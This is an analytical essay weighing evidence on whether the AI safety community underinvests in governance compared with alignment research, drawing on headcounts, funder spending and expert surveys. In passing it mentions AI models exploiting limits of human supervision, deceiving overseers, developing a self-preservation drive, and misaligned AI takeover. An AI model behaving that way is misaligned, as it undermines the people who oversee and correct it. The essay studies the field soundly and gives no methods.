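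The largest entry on the non-technical side is the European AI Office, with 50 people. It helps enforce a general AI law, and much of that work has little to do with the catastrophes that worry the alignment community. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people, guessed that only about a quarter of them worked on governing the most powerful systems.

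The table shows how some rough corrections change the ratio. The second row drops the smaller entry for Apart Research. The third also removes the European AI Office and counts only a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre and two similarly broad bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. The fourth also triples the staff listed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which is only a guess at how many McAleese missed. The last two rows move 100 people who test models at METR, Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute from the technical side to the other side, since governments and other outsiders can use their results.

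| Count | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's list | 620 | 489 | 1.3 |
| Duplicate removed | 610 | 489 | 1.2 |
| Broad bodies also reduced | 610 | 398 | 1.5 |
| Company staff also tripled | 790 | 438 | 1.8 |
| Broad bodies reduced, testers moved | 510 | 498 | 1.0 |
| All of these corrections | 690 | 538 | 1.3 |

So technical work has between as many people as governance and nearly twice as many. Applying every correction gives McAleese's original ratio, but only because the errors happen to cancel. None of these figures fits a community that ignores governance, though they also don't show that governance has enough people.

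The frontier companies lean further towards technical work than the rest of the field. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies where McAleese listed both kinds of staff, he counted 45 people in technical work and 20 in governance. Outside the frontier companies, with the duplicate removed, he counted 520 in technical work and 469 in governance. This difference fits Casper's final, narrower criticism much better than his earlier one. The company numbers are small and rough, though. It also isn't clear that more governance staff inside a company would help, since part of their job is to represent their employer.

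A reader asked McAleese for an update in 2026, but no comparable count seems to have appeared. The ratio may have changed a lot, because the field's largest funder has roughly tripled its spending since McAleese's count.

### The largest funder

That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

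The word "governance" isn't in the label. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) separately reports that its technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If these figures are comparable with the totals for the label, technical research received 27 per cent of the total in 2024 and 45 per cent in 2025, leaving $122 million and $194 million for everything else under the label.

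That remainder may or may not include governance. Coefficient Giving's September post describes a grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended it. But the post does not state whether his team's grants count towards the totals. If they do, governance received at most $194 million in 2025, and probably much less once security and training are subtracted. If they don't, governance could have received any amount in addition to the totals.

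Coefficient Giving has not published a total for its governance grants, so outsiders can't check Byrnes's guess about how it divides its money. Adding up the grants in its public database would give an incomplete total. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has explained that the database generally leaves out grants paid for by donors other than Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from those other donors in 2025, across all its causes.

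Coefficient Giving has at least a substantial governance operation. Until July 2026, Muehlhauser's team covered both American and international policy. Coefficient then hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank IFP, to take over American AI policy with his own team, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser kept governance and international policy. Having two teams for this work suggests that the funder considers institutions important.

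However, three of the four grants that Coefficient chose to highlight in September 2026 were for technical work. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, got more than $70 million over two years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million to start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The fourth grant, to Epoch, was for work closer to governance.

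### Why dollars and people give different answers

A funder that supports equal numbers of technical and policy researchers will probably spend much more on the technical ones, who need computing power and could earn far more at a company. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses tax returns to compare total spending with wages at two technical groups. MIRI, whose research was mostly mathematics, spent $1.60 for every dollar of wages, and Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models, spent $3.30. A policy institute's costs are presumably closer to MIRI's. If wages were equal, a funder that divided its money evenly between policy institutes and experimental groups would employ about two policy researchers for every experimental one.

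So technical work could receive, say, 60 per cent of the money even if most staff work on governance. The large grants of 2026 are not direct evidence that Coefficient places little value on governance.

The result also depends heavily on a few very large gifts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which works mostly on policy and advocacy, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. That was about twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in all the years the survey covered. The survey leaves the gift out of its chart of the field's funding. Including it would make it look as if most of the money in 2021 went to governance, although the institute had only about ten people on McAleese's list in 2025.

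Open Philanthropy made some large early bets on policy. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises governments on AI and national security. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* mentions that centre and GovAI among the grants Open Philanthropy made when few governments were thinking about AGI.

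Smaller funders' priorities vary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025. Tallinn's published priorities give governance substantial attention, including speed limits on AI, certificates for data centres, liability laws, committees with the power to veto AI projects, and off-switches. They also include technical items, such as controls built into chips.

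### People who changed their work

Byrnes's best example of how the field behaves was MIRI, and MIRI's own announcements support him. In 2020 MIRI reported that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its January 2024 strategy update put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. McAleese lists MIRI's group of ten technical researchers as ending in 2024 and a five-person advocacy group as starting that year.

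MIRI said it changed its work because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments intervened. The change refutes the conduct claim, at least for MIRI, but it is weak evidence about the sufficiency claim, since MIRI might only want more time for alignment.

METR is a more ambiguous example. It began as a model-testing project inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. McAleese counted 31 people at METR in 2025, compared with four at the Alignment Research Center. He classes all 31 as technical, and most of them do write code and run experiments. But METR has also helped design the companies' if-then commitments, as Berger and Oehlsen note in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. The example supports Byrnes if work is classified by who uses it, and Casper if it is classified by what staff spend their time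 doing.

In 2019 Christiano told newcomers that alignment was only one part of making AI go well. In April 2024 he took a job in another part, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested frontier models.

People have also moved in the other direction. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution and helped its leader, Geoffrey Irving, leave his post as chief scientist at the British AI Security Institute, a government body, to expand alignment research outside it. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of publicly breaking with OpenAI over safety. A critic could say that he should have changed his approach instead of moving to another company, while a defender could say that he trusted Anthropic's rules more. His move shows that he noticed competitive pressure, but not what he thought would relieve it.

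These are all famous people and organisations. Nobody seems to have tracked the careers of a fixed list of ordinary alignment researchers.

### Training and career advice

Casper's first explanation for the field's technical emphasis was that it had always been full of people trained to solve well-posed problems. Judging by the training programmes, he seems to have been right about where many recruits come from.

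The best-known programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), started as a side project by students connected with Stanford. They wanted a summer course to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving, which first funded the programme in 2019 with $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. It admits between 4 and 7 per cent of applicants and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Money for "fieldbuilding" can therefore add people to the technical side of the field years after a funder has spent it.

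80,000 Hours, the last of Byrnes's examples, ranks both technical safety research and AI governance and policy among its most highly recommended careers, so the community's main source of career advice does not appear to treat governance as secondary. But the charity also tells people to consider what they are good at. If most of its readers studied computer science or mathematics, balanced advice will still lead more of them into technical work than into governance.

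People can enter AI governance through fellowships specific to that work. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in that story feared that the community had too much influence over AI policy and would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. It would be hard for both these critics and those who say the community neglects governance to be completely right.

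In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues gave a fuller account of how the community recruits and persuades people. They examined how its epistemic culture, or shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge, forms in four places: online forums and career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone might come across the idea of AI catastrophe on a forum, take a career adviser's suggestion, win a prize for an essay on the subject, and then join a research group whose members followed the same path.

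A student who sees that every admired person in the field does interpretability will probably want to do it too, so a technical emphasis could plausibly outlast the reasons for it. But Ahmed and her colleagues also stressed that members of the community had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Once admired people move into governance, others can follow them there in the same way.

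Open Philanthropy's own prize is weak evidence against the harshest reading of their argument. Berger and Oehlsen report that Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that would change its views about AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. But a funder can reward dissent and still mostly pay people who agree with it, so one prize doesn't show how open the community is in general.

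### What funders found worth paying for

For several years, Open Philanthropy didn't know which policies would help. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by pushing AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy also thought that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is difficult to fund a policy campaign without knowing which policies it should demand, and easier to fund a mathematician's proposal for a specific research project.

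In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called progress on policy in 2024 "disappointing" and technical research "increasingly fruitful". California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and made developers assess risks before release. The US Senate's discussions of AI had produced no significant law, and a well-organised lobby against safety regulation had appeared. More capable models had begun to show behaviour that researchers had long predicted, such as exploiting the limits of human supervision, so researchers could study it directly.

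Berger also thought his organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety, the opposite of the mistake Casper describes. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. The rise to $157 million in 2025 was partly an attempt to catch up. Coefficient says it has generally tried to move money between causes until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. If it did this well, a lean towards technical work would reflect a judgement about results rather than a failure to think about institutions.

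The judgement could still have been wrong, because Berger's evidence shows that policy work had become harder, not that an extra dollar spent on it achieved less. The vetoed bill came close to succeeding, since it had passed the state legislature, and in September 2025 California enacted a narrower law on frontier AI, SB 53. Organised opposition can also be a reason to spend more on policy, since a campaign needs more money when it has opponents.

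Byrnes had predicted that a failed attempt at regulation could turn AI researchers against safety. Berger wrote that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents, though he couldn't tell how much of the backlash would have come anyway as AI became more valuable. This is still an example of the reaction Byrnes feared, and a reason for a funder to be careful about which laws its grantees promote.

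A shortage of organisations can sustain itself, because a funder in a hurry will find technical groups easier to support if they already have staff and a plan for growth. Coefficient's chief executive wrote in its 2025 letter that many of its best grants were possible only after it had recruited a founder or helped create the organisation. Watney, on joining Coefficient, said that many of the institutions the world needs for AI "don't exist yet". American tax law adds to the difficulty, because private foundations can pay for policy research but face heavy penalties if they fund lobbying. Donors can fund lobbying through other legal routes, and Forbes India's *Change agents* describes Tuna and Moskovitz's efforts to shape AI companies' work as including policy advocacy and "even lobbying".

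### Jobs and money from the companies

The frontier companies pay engineers extremely well. Coefficient complains in its 2025 letter that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company, and regard that work as comparably useful. Few law graduates who want to write AI policy get such offers. So even if equal numbers of people wanted to do technical and policy work, the pay would draw more of them into technical jobs, and into jobs at the companies.

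The companies' own grants have also favored technical research. In late 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research on interpretability, supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and similar problems. Two months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, had announced another $10 million, mainly to develop ways of testing models. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes both funds, and neither was meant for research on which laws should bind the companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has since chosen biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people as its priorities for making society more resilient to AI.

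We would expect this if the companies benefited from presenting catastrophic risk as an engineering problem, which is Casper's second explanation. But we would also expect it if they were simply paying for what they understand. Many people would be suspicious if OpenAI did fund the experts who advise governments on regulating OpenAI.

How companies respond to actual legislation is a better test, because a law can burden them. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill that the governor later vetoed, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic wrote that after amendments the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and a year later it endorsed SB 53. Both companies had large technical safety programmes at the time, so technical safety work doesn't predict very well whether a company will accept a law. A critic should look at each company's record on legislation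 instead of the size of its alignment team.

The people who pay for independent safety work also have money in AI. Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest, and said that any significant return would go to philanthropy. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. He also lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of frontier companies as funding sources whose money depends on the companies' value.

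That dependence was due to grow. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated the prospective new funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies going public. Chen notes that Anthropic had done so by late November 2026. If a worldwide pause made those companies' shares collapse, campaigners for the pause would lose much of their funding.

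This gives donors a financial reason to dislike a slowdown, but it doesn't make them prefer alignment research to every kind of governance. A law requiring outside audits, for example, might cost Anthropic's shareholders very little. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the donors' public positions either. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. Tuna told Forbes India that there was "immense competitive pressure" to develop the technology as fast as possible, and that managing the risks required coordination between companies and between countries. If money has influenced the field's priorities, it has probably done so more through the jobs, salaries and computing power that the companies can offer than through these donors' beliefs.

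### Governance on whose terms?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued in a July 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. They said that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of AI. A hospital's diagnostic program, for example, might be accurate in tests and still harm patients because overworked doctors stop checking its answers. Lazar and Nelson also argued that no single group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count or whose values AI should follow.

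One reply to Lazar and Nelson is that their picture of the field was too narrow. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature and found a large amount of work on practical problems with existing systems, well outside the debate about human extinction. Safety researchers therefore care about more harms than their critics sometimes suppose, but much of this work is also engineering, so Lazar and Nelson's complaint about method still applies.

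An alignment researcher could also reply that a sociotechnical approach still needs technical work. If nobody knows how to stop a system from deceiving its overseers, a company can't do it even if a representative committee orders it to. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace alignment research, but it leaves open who should decide how much risk is acceptable while the research continues.

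More money for governance from the same funders wouldn't necessarily satisfy Lazar and Nelson on that question. Berger and Oehlsen write that Coefficient concentrates on the worst risks, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and is typically sceptical of regulation that does little about them. It often finds proposed rules on smaller harms too restrictive. Coefficient funds people who disagree with it and with one another, but it still decides which disagreements to fund. Doubling its spending on treaties and audits would meet much of Casper's demand for government capacity and accountability, but would do very little to give the public a say in which dangers come first.

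The headcount does not show this disagreement. McAleese's count of 489 non-technical workers includes 15 at the AI Now Institute, which has long argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the power AI companies already have. These 15 clearly work on governance, but many of them would not consider themselves part of the alignment community.

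## What surveys of the field show

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked some people in the field whether they think it divides its people correctly, which a headcount can't show. The summit is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

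The organisers listed 14 kinds of work and asked attendees which most needed significantly more resources. The 58 who answered could each choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy led. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people. If everyone had made three choices at random, each kind of work would have averaged 21 per cent.

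Attendees also rated whether the community should put less or more work into several dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by a misaligned AI scored −0.14.

These answers are strong evidence against the claim that alignment is enough, at least for this group. Someone who believed it would have little reason to ask for more work on human takeovers, which obedient AI might make easier. Attendees also wrote memos for the summit, and the organisers reported broad agreement in the memos that the risks from aligned AI, such as concentrated power, could be as important as alignment. Their summary, which an AI mostly wrote and staff checked, doesn't give the number of memos that took this view.

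But the same answers support the neglect claim. The organisers asked almost exactly where one more person or grant would do the most good, and most of these leaders evidently thought that institutions needed the next dollar more than technical research did. Critics can therefore cite these answers as evidence that governance has had too little support, though they can't also accuse the same leaders of thinking that alignment is enough. The survey doesn't rule out the conduct claim either, because leaders can say that advocacy needs more money and then fund something else.

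The slight lean against work on misaligned AI (an average of −0.14) came almost entirely from attendees who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work. The leaders therefore disagreed about how important alignment is, and their views differed according to how soon they expected AGI.

### Objections to the summit survey

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, commented that the organisers had invited people partly because they held similar views. He described these as the views of "EA/Constellation/Trajan House", meaning effective altruism and two offices where many of its AI safety people work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this group did about 30 per cent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

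He also complained about the reading list. Several widely read memos by prominent people had argued for prioritising AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put them high on the list. He wrote that if organisers invite people who mostly agree, ask them to read an argument by some of the group's central figures and then poll them, the result mostly amplifies existing voices.

The organiser who replied thought the point about selection was fair for an event on existential risk, and conceded that some people took the survey after seeing the agenda and memos. But the organisers had picked out memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI did well in those votes, while some of the organisers' picks did not. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered before reading much, but did not have full data. Comparing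 early and late answers would show how much the memos affected the results.

Another commenter named five groups that the summit's usual circle leaves out or underrepresents: MIRI and people who think like it, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning, researchers on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, and Anthropic. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. It is hard to tell which way these gaps biased the result, because more people from Pause AI would presumably have raised the vote for advocacy, while more machine learning academics might have raised the vote for technical research.

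Kulveit's objection to the wording of the question about dangers seems the most damaging. The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or less to each danger "on the current margin". Some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and voted to increase everything, while others may have imagined a fixed one, where raising one danger meant lowering another. With a growing budget, an average of −0.14 would mean that attendees wanted less work on misaligned AI even if more would take no money from other dangers, whereas with a fixed budget it might only mean that they had to take money from it to fund something else. One attendee wrote that all the issues deserved much more support, and that their answers showed which seemed most neglected.

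The question about kinds of work doesn't have this problem, because attendees could only ask for increases. But it listed institutional work under at least four headings, including relations between China and the United States. An attendee who only slightly preferred institutional work to technical research could have given it all three choices, so technical research's tenth place probably understates how much these leaders wanted more of it.

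The published results also don't separate alignment researchers from everyone else at the summit. They describe the broad community Byrnes had in mind much better than they describe the people in Casper's three research areas.

### Two questions about the cause of disaster

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, came closer to asking alignment researchers about the sufficiency claim. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, or who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

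| Respondents | Mean risk from too little technical research | Mean risk from AI not doing what its deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 40% |
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| Other named employers | 19% | 28% |

For the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare the future with that of a similar world that had put enormous effort into the technical problem. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, running as simulated brains, who worked together for 200 subjective years before anyone built AGI. An answer of 30 per cent means the respondent thinks this effort would remove 30 percentage points of risk. Such a respondent considers technical research very valuable, but the answer doesn't show how much risk they think would remain.

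Testing the sufficiency claim requires subtracting the risk that more research could remove from the total risk from AI, but Bensinger did not ask the 44 respondents for the total. One forum reader who tried to predict the results gave both figures, putting the total at very roughly 7 per cent and the answer to Bensinger's first question at 4 per cent. That leaves about 3 points that even ten thousand researchers could not remove, for example because people might misuse an aligned AI.

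The second question covers only systems that fail to do what their deployers want, so it excludes an obedient AI that helps a general seize power. A respondent who expects alignment to go well could answer 1 per cent and still think that obedient systems will probably ruin the world.

If enough technical research would prevent every disaster from misaligned AI, respondents' first answer should be at least as high as their second. On average it was about 10 points lower. The answers from people at named employers other than MIRI imply that about a third of the risk from misaligned systems would remain after the enormous research effort. The true share could be higher, because some respondents included other problems that have technical solutions in their first answer.

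Several respondents explained the gap by what developers would do with the research. One, who gave 10 and 12 per cent, wrote that the people who build AGI might not follow the research even if it solved the necessary problems. Another, who gave 20 and 90 per cent, called enough technical research "necessary but not sufficient". A third, who gave 26 and 66 per cent, thought that developers might apply a solution badly or ignore it, that they might lose out to competitors if they used a method that made systems less capable, or that alignment might be impossible. The possibility that alignment is impossible has nothing to do with institutions, so the gap does not reflect only worry about governance and competition.

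Two other comments show how much the answers depend on the imaginary researchers. One respondent pointed out that a civilisation willing to stop everything for such a project must also be willing to give up a lot of competitiveness, which would by itself remove most of the risk. Bensinger had asked people to assume that nothing else about the world changed, but this respondent found it hard to separate the research from that willingness. Another, who gave 15 and 30 per cent, assumed that the ten thousand would hand a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, who might not follow it. The two answers would be basically the same if the researchers built the AGI themselves, so this respondent attributed half the risk from misaligned AI to the handover.

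Bensinger's survey had few respondents, and he warned that people with certain views might have been more likely to reply. Respondents also knew that he worked at MIRI and probably knew that he was very worried. Even so, they were less convinced of the need for technical research than he had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10 per cent chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategic research, 11 (58 per cent) saw a chance that high, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers.

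### Scenarios and slowdowns

Most surveys about AI risk have measured how likely respondents think disaster is, which gives little information about what would prevent it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes two large surveys of AI experts in general from the 2010s, and notes that people who found the subject silly may not have replied. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) instead asked safety and governance researchers which routes to disaster they found most likely. They invited 135 people in August 2020 and received 75 replies.

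The survey's definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI covers any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, so it includes disasters in which every AI system obeys its instructions. Respondents' mean estimate of the risk was 23 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent.

These figures can't be used as the total that Bensinger didn't ask for, because his respondents' average for misaligned AI alone, 40 per cent, was higher. The two groups must have differed, or reacted differently to the questions. About a fifth of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one in 43 in the earlier survey. Bensinger also noticed that Clarke and colleagues had offered 14 answers below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. To learn how much danger would remain after alignment,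 a researcher has to ask the same people about both the total risk and the risk from misaligned AI.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives only abbreviated results and its scenarios overlap, which makes it hard to separate the routes to disaster that need a misaligned system from those that don't. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post also objected that one question combined the danger of using AI too much with that of using it too little. A disaster and a missed opportunity may need very different remedies. Clarke and his co-authors defended the combination on the ground that humanity could have avoided both by making different decisions, but admitted that they should have explained this to respondents.

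AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more alignment researchers, about 125 of them (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Berg later wrote that the sample broadly supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. The survey covers far more people than the well-known researchers whose public statements are easy to find, and respondents did not have to put their names to a letter. Their support for a slowdown makes it harder to argue that ordinary alignment researchers are indifferent to the speed of the race. But, as with the signatories of the 2026 open letter, it doesn't show whether they think alignment would be enough.

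Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also asked about speed. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed wanted AGI built "eventually, but not soon". These researchers were only about 9 per cent of his 111 respondents, at most ten or so, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so the result adds little to AE Studio's.

Field's choice of questions is more revealing. He turned the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts into nine agree-or-disagree statements. They cover topics such as whether AGI is too far away to worry about, whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and whether people can always switch it off. None mentions laws, companies or competition. Field concludes that experts divide into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who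 thinks AI is perfectly controllable but fears the people who will control it doesn't fit well in either group. If the debate among experts is mostly about whether AI can be controlled, critics have some reason to object to how it is framed, even if few participants think control would be enough.

### How a wider group of experts sees competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts directly about competition. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks that AI could pose over the following five years.

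This panel is much broader than the alignment community. It includes specialists in discrimination, privacy and environmental harm, and only nine of the members who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier company. It also includes some people from the alignment debate. Casper co-wrote the paper, and many of its co-authors served on the panel.

The experts, who study the harms of AI in general, rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, among the most severe of the 24 risks. They estimated a 17 per cent chance that, if companies and governments carried on as before, such a race would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They gave misaligned AI about the same chance, and governance failure about 14 per cent.

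The experts were also fairly hopeful about competition. If organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, they thought the chance of a catastrophe from competition would fall from 17 to 7 per cent, and the chance of one from misalignment would fall to 9 per cent. One panellist thought developers could do a lot to calm the race by forming a jointly owned insurance company, through which they would set minimum standards and police one another. The panellist was less sure about rivalry between countries. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting figures have further to fall, so the drop doesn't prove that experts find competition easy to manage.

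Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the figures for competition and misalignment come from different, though overlapping, groups. Sixty-eight panellists claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 125 in misalignment. Experts may find the risks they study especially alarming. The categories also overlap. If a company in a hurry released a misaligned system that killed a million people, one expert might blame competition and another misalignment. Even someone who believed that solving alignment would be sufficient could rate competition as a severe risk, because racing companies might not wait for the solution.

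The study's results on the concentration of power are better evidence about whether alignment is sufficient, since an obedient system can make its owner too powerful. The experts gave concentration of power an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which fell only to 11 per cent with pragmatic efforts. When all the panellists chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included it, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often. Many people who study AI risk evidently fear what owners will do with obedient systems, although the study doesn't show how many of them are alignment researchers.

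### The question nobody has asked

None of these surveys asked how much danger would remain if researchers solved alignment, and there appears to be no published survey of alignment researchers that did. Clarke and colleagues asked how likely catastrophe would be if people associated with effective altruism and similar movements did no further work on AI safety or governance, but this takes away both kinds of work at once. A more useful question would be:

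> Suppose somebody publishes a method tomorrow that makes any AI system, however capable, reliably pursue its operator's goals, and nothing else about the world changes. How likely is it that, by 2100, AI will lead to human extinction or to most people permanently losing any say over their future, whether to machines or to other people?

"Nothing else changes" is there because one respondent thought people in Bensinger's imaginary world must also be more patient. The last phrase is there because attendees interpreted the summit organisers' term "permanent human disempowerment" in different ways. One attendee did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences kept a major influence. Under a loose version of that rule, a dictatorship run with obedient machines might not count either, since a dictator's preferences are human.

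Respondents should give three probabilities: one for the world they expect, one for a world where the method exists but is optional for developers and adds 10 per cent to the cost of a system, and one for a world where every powerful system uses the method. The table shows how three invented respondents might answer.

| Respondent | World as expected | Method available | Every system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
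| Ana | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Ben | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Chloe | 30% | 25% | 20% |

Only Ana fits the critics' description, because she thinks nearly all the danger is gone once the method exists. Ben thinks alignment would be enough if everybody used it, but expects competition to stop many developers from doing so. Chloe is afraid of the operators. All three might support a pause and spend their careers on interpretability, so neither AE Studio's result nor their publications would distinguish them.

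Before they see any answers, the researchers running the survey should decide what counts as believing the sufficiency claim. One reasonable rule is that the second probability must be less than a tenth of the first. They could also tell half the respondents that the method adds 1 per cent to the cost of a system and the other half that it adds 50 per cent. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how strongly alignment researchers expect competition to affect what companies adopt.

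The sample should come from a list fixed in advance, like the one suggested for scoring public statements. This list should cover five years of conference papers and the alignment staff of nonprofits and government institutes as well as companies. Somebody with no known position in the dispute should run the survey, keep the answers anonymous, and send the questions without a reading list. If 200 people chosen at random all replied, the measured share who believed the sufficiency claim would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

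Not everyone invited would reply. Response rates were about 10 per cent for Field's survey, 38 per cent for Bensinger's and 56 per cent for Clarke's. If 60 per cent answered this time, and a fifth of them believed that alignment would be enough, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on what the non-respondents thought. The organisers would need to follow up with at least some non-respondents, perhaps by paying a random group of them well for five minutes of their time.
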